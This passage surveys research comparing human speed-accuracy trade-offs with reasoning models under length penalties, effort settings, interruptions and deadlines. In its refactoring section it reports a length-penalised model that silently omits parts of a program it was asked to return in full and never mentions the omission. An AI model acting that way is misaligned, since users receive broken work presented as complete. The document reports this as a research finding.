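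That comparison favours lower effort because it sets a finished trace against one that is usually unfinished. Carlon and colleagues therefore also stopped every trace at 512 tokens and split the accuracy difference by which traces had finished. Lower effort was ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points overall. The table shows the main parts of that lead, as ranges over the eight comparisons.

| State at 512 tokens | Points added to lower effort's lead |
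|---|---|
| Lower effort finished, high effort still reasoning | +3.4 to +15.8 |
| Both still reasoning | −1.0 to +3.2 |
| Both finished | −1.5 to +0.1 |

Most of lower effort's advantage came from finishing earlier. Where both traces were unfinished, none of the eight differences in accuracy was statistically reliable. High effort could still be more accurate when the model had time to finish. For these models and questions, lower effort looks more like a lower threshold than a change in the quality of reasoning. The effort setting clearly changed how soon these models finished, although it had hardly changed trace length in Hu and Wang's arithmetic experiment.

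The drift-diffusion model doesn't predict this advantage. A person with a high threshold who gets interrupted can give whichever answer is ahead. They have seen at least as much evidence as someone with a lower threshold who has already answered, so they should be right at least as often. But an unfinished reasoning trace may hold no usable answer. The gap was even larger on competition mathematics problems without answer options, 33.5 to 42.0 points at the length where lower effort stopped, although Carlon and colleagues ran each condition only once on those problems.

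A lower effort setting changes how the models reason from the beginning, rather than only lowering the threshold for stopping. A simple classifier could identify which of three effort settings produced a trace from its first 64 tokens with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Lower-effort traces contained more digits and mathematical operators and fewer mentions of alternative strategies. These differences had little effect on the accuracy of unfinished traces.

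#### A request for concise reasoning

Instructions had a more mixed effect on Qwen3-14B. A prompt that asked for concise reasoning and stated a token limit shortened its traces by 12–17%, but accuracy at matched lengths changed by only a point or two in either direction. Carlon and colleagues tested another instruction, which asked the model to reason concisely and make a usable answer its top priority, by running each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions eight times.

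When they stopped the model at 512 tokens, this instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing earlier, since the share of traces that had already ended with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But accuracy was also 2.7 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0) in the 2,476 pairs of traces where neither had finished. By 2,048 tokens the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

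So a request for speed slightly improved unfinished reasoning, whereas Rae and colleagues found that speed instructions made people's evidence worse. The model may have reasoned no better and only put its most promising line of argument first, as the instruction asked. That would help when the reasoning is cut off early and make no difference later. The pairs in which both traces are unfinished are also a selected group, because the instruction changes which traces are still running.

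None of these experiments compared a model before and after training with a length penalty, although that training is the most likely source of a lasting change in the quality of reasoning. Researchers could cut both versions' traces at the same lengths and compare the answers. Training might or might not make the reasoning worse, since one model in *DLER* kept its accuracy with far fewer tokens, while another collapsed under a plain length penalty. The comparison would need several traces per question, because length training may also make a model's answers less consistent from one attempt to the next.

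### Confidence in hurried answers

A person who stops sooner should also be less sure of the answer. In the simple drift-diffusion model, every decision made at a given threshold ends with the same amount of evidence, and lowering the threshold reduces that amount. For the solver who halved the threshold, accurate confidence would fall by 15 percentage points.

*Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) points out that this account can't be complete. If every decision ended with the same evidence, people would be equally confident in all their answers, but their confidence varies and is often lower when an answer has taken longer. The paper's results favour the view that confidence reflects the accumulated evidence minus a discount for the time taken, and that people don't match this discount perfectly to the task. A hurried person would then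 have less evidence, which lowers confidence, but also a smaller discount, which raises it.

Speed pressure can change confidence only slightly. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, speed instructions lowered average confidence from 4.65 to 4.55 on a six-point scale. Yet by the standard measure, the M-ratio, people's confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The M-ratio is 1 when confidence reflects all the information behind the choice, and it rose from 0.51 under accuracy instructions to 0.74 under speed instructions.

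This happens because evidence keeps arriving after people answer. Someone who answers too soon because of a random fluctuation often notices the mistake a moment later, whereas someone who had time and still got it wrong probably had poor evidence. Hurried people therefore make more errors, but more of those errors are easy to detect. A measure that accounted for decision timing showed no difference between the instructions, so people hadn't become better judges of their own answers.

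Carlon and colleagues found that the GPT-OSS models' wrong answers at lower effort often came with near certainty. If the models were similar to people, an early wrong answer would come with some doubt. After a completed lower-effort trace, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 on 20.9% to 36.0% of questions, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% for high-effort traces cut at the same length.

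Whether lower effort still looks better overall depends on how heavily the score penalizes confident wrong answers. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A guess spread evenly over four options has a log loss of 1.4, while giving the correct answer a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a log loss of 9.2. The unfinished high-effort traces did better on log loss in all eight comparisons. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, has a maximum, and lower effort did better on it in seven of the eight.

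These probabilities differ from human confidence ratings because a finished trace usually states its conclusion, and a model that has just written that the answer is C will give C a high probability partly for that reason. A finished high-effort trace with a wrong conclusion might produce the same near certainty, so the figures don't show that low effort makes a model more overconfident than high effort. They are still evidence that the probability of an early answer can be a poor guide to whether the model should keep thinking.

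More thinking also corrected fewer mistakes than the human findings might suggest. When Carlon and colleagues let Qwen3-14B continue from reasoning that had led to a wrong answer, it reached the right one in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases, compared with 20.0% to 30.1% when it had to answer immediately. It kept its original wrong answer in 35.8% to 55.8% of the continuations.

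## Announced deadlines and interrupted reasoning

A length penalty reduces the reward a little for each extra token, whereas a deadline has no effect on the reward until it passes, when the whole reward is lost. A solver facing a deadline should therefore accept weaker evidence as time runs out, which a constant per-token penalty doesn't require.

### Why the threshold should fall

If all the problems are equally hard and each second carries the same penalty, the best evidence threshold stays constant throughout the decision. Someone whose evidence reaches a given total after three seconds is in the same position as someone who reached it after one, because the time already used can't be recovered and the next second carries the same penalty for both.

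Under a deadline, waiting gets riskier. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or late answer earns nothing. Someone who answers now has a probability p of being right. Waiting a moment would raise it to p + Δ, but there is a probability h that the deadline passes first. Waiting is worthwhile only if

(1 − h) · (p + Δ) > p

If p is 0.7 and h is 0.1, waiting has to raise accuracy by about 8 percentage points to be worthwhile. At the deadline, a guess between two options earns half a point on average and waiting earns nothing, so the best threshold is zero.

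A person with a perfect sense of time can keep h at zero until the last instant, which allows a high threshold that drops steeply at the end. For someone with a poor sense of time, h starts to rise earlier, so the threshold should start to fall earlier and fall more gradually. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) attributes this result to Frazier and Yu (2008). Shorter deadlines should also make the threshold fall sooner.

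### What people do as a deadline approaches

Karşılar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten people who judged moving dots with no deadline, an 800-millisecond deadline or a 1,000-millisecond deadline. A correct answer earned about one cent and a late one earned nothing. Among answers given within 800 milliseconds, the shorter deadline reduced the average response time from 602 to 519 milliseconds and accuracy from 96% to 90%. The longer deadline had almost the same effect.

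People's answers in the last 50 milliseconds were 78% correct under the shorter deadline and 76% correct under the longer one, although only four people gave enough answers that late to be included in the second figure. If people's thresholds had fallen to zero, these answers would have been guesses. People with a poor sense of time also didn't start losing accuracy sooner. Slower answers were slightly less accurate, but Ratcliff's version of the drift-diffusion model produces this pattern even with a constant threshold.

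Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016) got a different result with a 1.4-second deadline in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*. Their 21 participants gained half a cent for a correct answer, lost half a cent for a wrong one and lost five cents for a late one. With those payoffs, if someone is 70% sure and waiting carries a 1% chance of being late, they should wait only if it adds more than 5 percentage points of accuracy.

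The deadline reduced the median response time from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 86.8% to 77.8%. The typical participant missed it on only 0.14% of trials. Slower answers were steadily less accurate, and estimated accuracy right at the deadline was 50.4%, about chance. Peak accuracy was also lower with the deadline (84%) than without it (90%), so people seem to have started with a lower threshold for answering and then lowered it further. They lowered it in roughly a straight line, whereas the best strategy would have been to hold it nearly flat and drop it steeply at the end.

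The brain may achieve this without changing the threshold. Murphy and colleagues recorded electrical activity related to preparing a hand movement. Activity for the chosen hand reached about the same level before a response with or without the deadline, but activity for the other hand was closer to that level under the deadline. They infer an urgency signal, a growing push towards both answers. It has the same effect on behaviour as a falling threshold, because less evidence is needed to trigger a response.

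Murphy and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments missed the effect because their penalties for lateness were too small or their deadlines too short. Murphy and colleagues' own data fit the second explanation better, because accuracy also fell to about chance at the deadline in two experiments they reanalysed, which had a 1.5-second deadline and no explicit penalty for missing it. People may need more than a second to adjust a threshold during a decision. The methods also differed. Murphy and colleagues estimated accuracy at the deadline from a fitted curve, while Karşılar and colleagues measured it directly from the last answers.

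### Fast guesses

In Ollman's account, hurried people mix careful decisions with blind guesses. Guesses take very little time, so the fastest answers should be the least accurate, whereas a falling threshold makes the slowest answers the least accurate.

Suppose careful decisions take 600 milliseconds and are 95% accurate, while guesses take 250 milliseconds and are 50% accurate. Someone who guesses on 40% of trials gets 77% right in an average of 460 milliseconds. Guesses account for 87% of the errors, so the average error takes 296 milliseconds and the average correct answer takes 509. The simple drift-diffusion model predicts no such gap, so the gap helps distinguish guessing from a lower threshold, which could look the same from overall accuracy and average time.

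Yellott turned this into a test. If P is the share of correct answers, and M_c and M_e are the average times of correct answers and errors, then

time of a careful decision = (P · M_c − (1 − P) · M_e) / (2P − 1)

The guesses cancel out because they are right as often as they are wrong. In the example, the formula recovers the 600 milliseconds, and would for any share of guesses below 100%. As pressure increases, the result should therefore stay the same if people only guess more often, but fall if pressure lowers their threshold.

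Both accounts can be partly right. Murphy and colleagues found a small percentage of fast, inaccurate answers alongside the decline in slow ones.

### Interrupting a model

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted reasoning models partway through problems. They recorded a complete reasoning trace for each problem, then cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted a message and let the model continue. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems came from grade-school mathematics, MATH, the AIME and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They told the models at the start that the user might interrupt, but not when.

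#### Hard stops

In one condition, the inserted text ended the reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. Accuracy was generally higher when the text was inserted later, as it is in people when the signal to answer comes later.

Wu and colleagues also grouped AIME problems by the length of the complete trace, as a rough measure of difficulty. For Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Magistral, a hard stop had almost no effect on accuracy for the problems with the shortest traces. It reduced accuracy on those in the middle and did little further harm on those with the longest, which the models mostly got wrong even without a hard stop. The drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern, including the result for the hardest problems, which most of the training experiments left unclear.

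Stopped models sometimes kept reasoning in their final answers, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. After an early stop on a hard problem, the answer could be up to ten times as long as usual. When the researchers also forced the model to begin its answer in the required format, mathematics answers became shorter and less accurate. This had little effect on programming, where the models kept reasoning in code comments. Counting only the tokens in the trace therefore understates how much a stopped model writes, and limiting the trace may not get the user a faster reply.

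#### Requests to speed up

In another condition, the inserted text acknowledged, in the model's own voice, a request to answer as soon as possible, but the model could continue reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS usually wrote less afterwards, while Magistral's output length changed little. A request near the end of a trace sometimes made the output longer because the model discussed the request.

Accuracy held up on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on the AIME and LiveCodeBench. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call panic, in which a model abandons its reasoning almost immediately after the request. They count an attempt as panic if the model ends its reasoning within the first 1% of its remaining space. Changing this cutoff to 0.5% or 2% barely affected the rates, and human judgements agreed with the 1% cutoff in 45 of 50 cases. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B panicked.

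| Share of the trace written before the request | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors after speed-up requests at the 30% point. Wu and colleagues also attribute up to 80% of the lost accuracy to panic. The two figures may differ because the second measure subtracts answers that changed from wrong to right.

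#### Abandoned reasoning compared with fast guesses

Panic resembles fast guessing because most of the new errors come from a minority of attempts that the request causes to end almost immediately. The other attempts continue and lose little accuracy.

But a fast guess uses no evidence, whereas a model that abandons its reasoning still has everything it wrote before the request. In one example, GPT-OSS was calculating the probability that a lottery player who has won a prize has won the grand prize. It had found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and was checking that number when the request arrived. It stopped checking and divided 1/210 by 115/210, but wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115. The model had nearly all the evidence it needed, and further checking might have caught the arithmetic slip.

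If the threshold dropped suddenly, attempts that already had enough evidence to pass the new one could also stop immediately. These stops should become more common later in the trace, as evidence builds up. But panic became less common later in the trace, which counts against this explanation if the panic rates include immediate stops that gave correct answers.

Part of the effect may be obedience, since the inserted text contained a promise to give a solution "without delay" and stopping at once is a literal way to keep it. GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than GPT-OSS-20B (52.8% versus 30.7%). A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model followed the request more closely than the 8-billion-parameter version and lost more accuracy on hard problems. However, three sizes of Qwen3 showed no clear trend.

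Asking for terse reasoning from the start doesn't prevent panic. With a prompt that asks for very short steps, panic occurred in 13.1% of Qwen3-8B's AIME attempts when the later request came at the 30% point, compared with 3.8% without that prompt.

Asking a model to hurry seems less harmful when the request comes before it starts. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six models 2,017 questions with or without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Urgency shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on everyday questions, 8.4% on grade-school mathematics and 5.5% on graduate-level science. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets. On the science questions, five of the six models improved, and Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency leads to more efficient reasoning. One of the largest gains, from 33.8% to 38.0%, came from a model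 that wrote only 0.8% less, so shorter answers are unlikely to explain it. As noted earlier, requesting concise reasoning at the start also slightly improved Qwen3-14B's unfinished answers. A model told in advance can adjust its reasoning from the start, although no experiment has compared early and late requests on the same models and problems.

### Strict output limits

A strict limit on output works like a deadline measured in tokens. In *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 open models, mostly from 2024, on mathematics problems. They enforced the limit either by cutting the output off or by inserting "Time's Up!" 25 tokens before the limit and asking for a final answer. The warning gave higher accuracy at tight limits for every dataset and prompt style, because a model cut off mid-sentence often hasn't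 stated an answer.

Giving a provisional answer first helped even more. With 175 tokens per grade-school problem, Qwen-2.5-32B got 56.3% right when asked to reason step by step and 88.8% when asked to answer first, then check. Answering first gives the model an answer to fall back on, which an interrupted person already has.

Tight limits also changed which models did best. With step-by-step prompts and limits of 100 to 400 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 beat the 14-billion version on grade-school problems because its solutions were about 14% shorter. On MATH problems with limits of up to 1,000 tokens, the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32B beat reasoning models of the same size, whose accuracy rose more slowly at first. As in Heitz and Engle's experiment, the result of a comparison depends on how much time, or how many tokens, the limit allows.

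A limit can also help if it falls at the right point. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut reasoning traces from six models at many points and sampled 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 points below the peak. These figures probably overstate the waste, because Guan and colleagues picked each peak after seeing the accuracy estimates. With 16 answers and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone typically moves an estimate by about 11 points, so the highest of many estimates will often be too high.

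### When the late answers are the valuable ones

With a falling threshold, answers given near the deadline are the worst. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, found the opposite in a model whose answers could arrive too late to use. They simulated an automated laboratory that must accept or reject a sample before the next step begins. If the model's answer is late, the system rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses a point, and rejecting one earns nothing and incurs a tiny deduction for labour. An answer's value is its expected gain over rejecting the sample.

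Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 decisions in a fast mode and again in a thinking mode, with prompts that allowed 60 seconds. Barazandeh and colleagues then applied a 2.1-second deadline to the recorded times. In thinking mode, 45% of answers met the deadline, but the late answers were worth about five times as much on average (0.251 points versus 0.051).

Averaging accuracy and speed separately hides this. Let t be the share of answers that arrive on time, and v_on and v_late the average values of on-time and late answers. Someone who multiplies the on-time share by the average value of all answers predicts

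t · [t · v_on + (1 − t) · v_late]

but the system delivers only t · v_on. The prediction is therefore too high by

t · (1 − t) · (v_late − v_on)

Here the error is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. The prediction is 0.073 points per decision, but the thinking mode produced only 0.023. (If some answers were unusable for other reasons, the error would be multiplied by the share that were valid, but all of these answers were valid.) Comparing only similar decisions lowers the prediction to 0.047, which is still about twice what the thinking mode produced.

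The gap arises because 96% of the on-time answers in thinking mode used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.526 on average, but none arrived in time. The model may also have thought longer on decisions where a good answer was worth more, so the difference doesn't measure how much thinking improved any one decision.

A repeat with 300 new decisions showed the same gap, with late answers worth 0.206 and on-time ones 0.066. Under the deadline, fast mode did better in the main experiment and thinking mode did better in the repeat, but the difference in the repeat could have been due to chance, so it is still unclear which mode is better. In a separate experiment that generated new answers for each deadline, thinking mode's advantage over fast mode was 0.005 points with a 2.1-second deadline and 0.123 with a 60-second one.

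The result also depends on how the system handles late answers. If it accepted the sample instead, separate averages would understate the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds.

Stating the actual deadline in the prompt made little difference for Haiku's thinking mode and Claude Opus 5.5. It changed the delivered value by an estimated 0.02 points at most, although the experiment couldn't rule out changes of up to about 0.05. Under the theory, a model should settle for weaker evidence so that its answer arrives in time, but neither model clearly did this.

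### Whether models know how much time has passed

A solver can lower its threshold as a deadline approaches only if it knows how much time is left. A model can't work this out from its own token count, because generation speed varies. When Barazandeh and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous requests to one processor from 8 to 56, Qwen3-8B generated each thinking answer about half as fast. A 45-second deadline allowed roughly 1,500 tokens before the increase and 600 after it. The share of thinking answers that arrived in time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

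Models do treat longer texts as taking longer to produce. When Wang and colleagues showed models two replies and asked which had taken longer to generate, the models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time without hints. When timestamps contradicted the lengths and the prompt also gave token counts, the two reasoning models still got at least 94% right, while the smallest ordinary models got 16% or less. But the task only requires comparing two finished texts, so a model could do it well without any sense of its own speed.

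Models do much worse when asked how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked models from four families to estimate how long 68 tasks would take them. The estimates were four to seven times too long, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. Estimates made after the tasks were wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. The models seem to have learned how long such tasks take people.

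Access to a clock can help. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), telling GPT-4.1 how much time was left in a negotiation raised its share of completed deals from 44.7% to 72.0%. Most models improved, but only five of ten comparisons were statistically reliable. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, completed the most deals, partly because long reasoning leaves less time for offers. *Timely Machine* (2026) prompts a model to check a clock frequently so that it doesn't misjudge the time. But *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents work for as long as the user requests, notes that agents keep failing even when they have timestamps.

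A model without a clock should, by Frazier and Yu's reasoning, lower its threshold early because it is very unsure how much time is left. With a reliable clock, it could reason normally for longer and speed up near the end. Wang and colleagues came closest to observing this in a game where a model searches a grid for a bomb. The prompt stated the remaining time at every step, and each token the model wrote used up some of it. QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote less per step as time ran down, while Qwen-2.5-72B, which was already brief, hardly changed. Shorter steps are consistent with a falling threshold, but a direct test would also have to measure whether move quality fell as the countdown neared zero.

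## Shortcuts and biased answers under pressure

In the drift-diffusion model, hurried people make more errors because noise matters more when there is less evidence. The evidence still favours the correct answer on average, so accuracy stays at chance or better even with a very low threshold or blind guessing. Yet on some tasks, people who answer very quickly are wrong more than half the time, because something in the problem suggests a quick but wrong answer.

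### Errors that follow a misleading cue

In the flanker task, people see a row of five arrows and report which way the middle one points. The outer four, called flankers, point either the same way as the middle one or the opposite way. *Conditional accuracy in response interference tasks* (Stins, Polderman and colleagues, 2008) describes an explanation by Gratton, Coles and Donchin, in which people first take in all the arrows at once, then narrow their attention to the middle one. Four flankers outweigh one middle arrow, so an answer based on the first phase tends to follow the flankers.

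Gratton and colleagues found that when the flankers conflicted with the target, answers given in under 250 milliseconds were less accurate than chance. Accuracy on these trials rose steeply to near perfect as answers got slower. When the flankers agreed with the target, accuracy was near perfect at every speed.

Stins and colleagues found the same dip below chance in 12-year-olds, for answers faster than 400 milliseconds. For answers slower than 600 milliseconds, misleading flankers no longer affected accuracy. The same children also pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a disc, which could appear on the side opposite the correct key. In that task, accuracy never fell below chance, even when the disc's location was misleading. *Evaluating Cognitive Action Control Using Eye-Movement Analysis* reports that in an eye-movement version of this task, the fastest responses were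 62% correct when location was misleading and 93% correct when it was helpful. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore depends on how strongly the cue influences the response.

These figures compare fast and slow answers given under the same instructions, so they don't show that pressure causes the errors. In *How time pressure disrupts inhibitory control*, Ding, Wu and Tian (2026) told 40 adults that their time was limited, although it wasn't. The warning made them faster and less accurate, especially when the flankers were misleading.

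The drift-diffusion model can accommodate this pattern if the drift rate is negative at first and turns positive later. Lowering the threshold then adds more than random errors, because more decisions end while the evidence still favors the wrong answer.

### Beliefs, habits and cheaper methods

The misleading cue can also be something a person already believes. For example, people may accept the argument "All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they believe the conclusion, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. This tendency is called belief bias. In 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes gave some people 10 seconds to judge each argument and others as long as they liked. People with the time limit relied more on belief and less on logic.

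Time pressure also brings out habits. In 2019 Hardwick and colleagues had people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols for four days, then changed some of the pairings. People learned the new pairings easily and used them when they had time, but they often pressed the old key when they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the symbol appeared. The habit remained, but with more time people could replace the old response before making it. *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* describes a model in which fast choices mostly follow prior tendencies and slower ones also reflect the evidence. Simulations of the model reproduce the flanker dip below chance.

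People can also respond to pressure by changing their method. In 1988 Payne, Bettman and Johnson asked people to choose between gambles with no time limit, with 25 seconds or with 15 seconds. At 25 seconds, people mainly worked faster and became slightly more selective. At 15 seconds, they also ignored more of the information and switched from evaluating each gamble fully to comparing all the gambles on one feature at a time. This made sense because, in the researchers' simulations, simple rules that started with the most important feature did better under tight limits than a full calculation that ran out of time.

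Under length pressure, a reasoning model could write the same steps in fewer words without risk. It could also leave out part of the task or use a method that takes less computation, but both of these carry some risk.

### Correct answers that come first

Time pressure does little harm to people whose first answer is already right. Bago and De Neys tested how common correct first answers are, using problems such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer seems to be 10 cents but is 5. People gave a first answer under a tight deadline while holding a pattern of dots in memory, then a second answer with no time limit. Many of those who ended up right had been right the first time. If deliberation usually corrected a wrong intuition, most of them would have started out wrong.

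This is compatible with belief bias getting worse under a time limit. The accuracy lost to hurrying is the share of people who would have corrected a wrong first answer with more time, minus the share who would have changed a right answer to a wrong one. People whose first and final answers would both be right, or both be wrong, don't affect the result.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 150 newly written problems of this kind to people and to OpenAI's models. People got 38% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. When the researchers kept GPT-4 from writing out its reasoning by asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, its accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and tempting wrong answers rose from none to 10%. GPT-3, an older model, depended much more on written reasoning. Asking it to use algebra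 cut its tempting wrong answers from 80% to 29%, though many of its other answers were also wrong.

Reasoning models also seem to form a first guess. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that a model reaches a preliminary answer as soon as it reads a question, and reflects at length when its later reasoning disagrees with it. The table shows their figures for a character-counting task in Chinese. The last two columns divide the questions by how far the first guess deviated.

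| Model | Correct, direct answer | Correct after reasoning | Tokens, smaller deviation | Tokens, larger deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 716 | 866 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 944 | 1,229 |

A fixed charge per token would therefore cost most on the questions where the first guess needs the most correcting.

### What length pressure should do

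The human findings predict that length pressure should hurt accuracy most where the quick answer and the correct answer differ. Suppose a model's careful answers are right 95% of the time, while its quick answers are always right when an obvious cue helps and always wrong when the cue misleads. If a length penalty raises the share of quick answers from 10% to 30%, accuracy rises from 95.5% to 96.5% on questions where the cue helps and falls from 85.5% to 66.5% on questions where it misleads.

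| Problems | Accuracy with 10% quick answers | Accuracy with 30% quick answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cue helps | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| Cue misleads | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| Benchmark in which 10% of cues mislead | 94.5% | 93.5% |

The benchmark score falls by one point, which hides a fall of 19 points on the misleading problems.

Training can favour a shortcut even when it causes errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.85 points with the careful method and 0.95 with the shortcut, because the shortcut uses fewer tokens, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the careful method is right on 98% of training problems, it earns 0.83 points on average. The shortcut earns more if it is right on at least 88% of them. After training, the model may keep using the shortcut on problems where it works much less often.

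### A spelling check and a refactoring task

In the closest test so far, from early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which applies only to correct answers. The model attempted each problem eight times, and the penalty's strength, α, was 0.4 in the main run. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up. The researchers then looked for shortcuts in tasks unrelated to mathematics.

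One task was to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". The original model recited the words and checked each in turn, and was right in 94% of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with the penalty, it was right in 84%. In half of the wrong attempts, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and reported no mistakes.

That is about eight attempts. Without them, the penalised model would have made about eight errors, close to the original model's six, so the change of method can explain most of the loss. The penalised model also chose the paragraph method at the beginning of its trace. This resembles the change of method that Payne and colleagues saw at 15 seconds, and differs from a model abandoning its reasoning partway through when told to hurry. Asking the penalised model to think step by step brought back the word-by-word check, so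 it was still able to do it.

The result fits the prediction, since a quick look suggests that the text has no mistakes when it has one. The same shortcut would have given the right answer on a text without mistakes. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from a single text and a 10-point gap between two sets of 100 attempts is only moderately unlikely to be chance. The comparison was also with the model before any of this training, so the mathematics training itself may have contributed.

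The second task does include a comparison with a model trained without a penalty. The model received the code for a class, a bundle of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used that method and return the whole program. The most heavily penalised version was trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6, and made 50 attempts at each problem.

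The model's accuracy dropped sharply on two of the problems. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the rest of the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been, leaving out everything after that point. None of the missing methods needed changes, so the researchers reordered the code to put a method that did need an edit near the end, and performance recovered fully.

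The penalised model therefore dropped text it only had to copy and kept the edits that mattered. The researchers conclude that it still essentially completed the task. That seems generous, because the request was for the full working program, and anything that relied on the missing methods would break. The model didn't mention the omission in its traces, and a language model that read them couldn't detect it.

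Neither shortcut could have earned a reward in training, because training contained only mathematics. The model seems to have learned a general preference for methods that use less compute, much as people in Hardwick's experiment carried an old response into a task where it was wrong. The preference may not show up often in ordinary use. On 100 real chat requests, an AI judge found the penalised model's answers about as confused, incomplete and prone to fabrication as those of a model trained without the penalty.

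### When more reasoning brings in the distraction

In Gratton's account of the flanker task, distraction fades with time, but in some language models it grows with longer reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for example, an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and similar matters, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it was asked to reason more. When the researchers used irrelevant computer code instead of the statements, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

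A possible explanation is in the traces, where the models considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. People in the flanker task work in the opposite order, starting with all the arrows and narrowing down to the one that matters. Because the models returned to the irrelevant material as their traces got longer, length pressure should improve accuracy on such problems.

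Gema and colleagues found a similar result in a more realistic task, where models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated best with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but less informative. Showing the model a few students with their grades largely corrected this.

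The effect varies by model and task. When asked for more reasoning, OpenAI's o3 stayed about as accurate on the fruit problems and became more accurate on the version with code. Gema and colleagues also found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, whereas they designed their own tasks to find cases where longer reasoning fails. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Some of their most dramatic figures are also weaker evidence about cause. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but that comparison ranks five answers to each question by length, with no length requested. A model may write more because it is already going wrong. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same method on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers did worse on two benchmarks and better on the other two, but with distractors in the prompt they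 did worse on all four.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with such comparisons. In a small reasoning model, wrong answers contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as right ones. If those words caused the errors, preventing the model from writing them should have raised accuracy. Doing so saved about 1,000 tokens per answer on MATH but left accuracy almost unchanged, so the words were mostly a sign that the model was having trouble rather than the cause of it.

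### Biases that grow with the trace

A model has position bias if its choice depends on where an option appears in the list. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that in 12 of 13 combinations of model and multiple-choice test, questions with longer traces showed more position bias, even after allowing for accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. These results contradict the expectation that careful reasoning removes shallow shortcuts like this one.

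Long traces might again be a symptom of difficulty, since a model that can't work out the answer may write a lot and then default to its preferred answer position. To test this, the researchers cut traces at different points and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter model shifted to its preferred position in 16% of continuations from early points and 32% from late ones. This is better evidence, but only long traces have late points, so the later group may contain harder questions. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 had very little position bias overall, with a score of 0.019, though the score was 0.071 in the longest quarter of its traces.

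Shorter reasoning might replace one bias with another. *More Thinking, More Bias* also found position bias in direct answers. This bias was strong in one model family, weak in another, and unrelated to trace length. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models all showed stronger position bias when asked to explain their reasoning before an economic choice, and in one the bias reversed direction. However, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced the bias when models answered questions using several documents. The results may differ because a model can check whether a document contains the answer but has nothing to check an economic preference against.

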